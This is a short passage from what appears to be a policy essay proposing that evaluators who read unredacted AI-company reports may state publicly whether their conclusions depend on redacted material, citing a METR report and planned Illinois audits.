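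Lawmakers could reduce that dependence by giving any evaluator who reads an unredacted report the right to state publicly whether its conclusions rely on the missing material. One sentence would usually be enough. In its report on the four companies, METR wrote that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement tells readers whether the published evidence is sufficient and reveals very little to rivals. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be a natural place to introduce this right.
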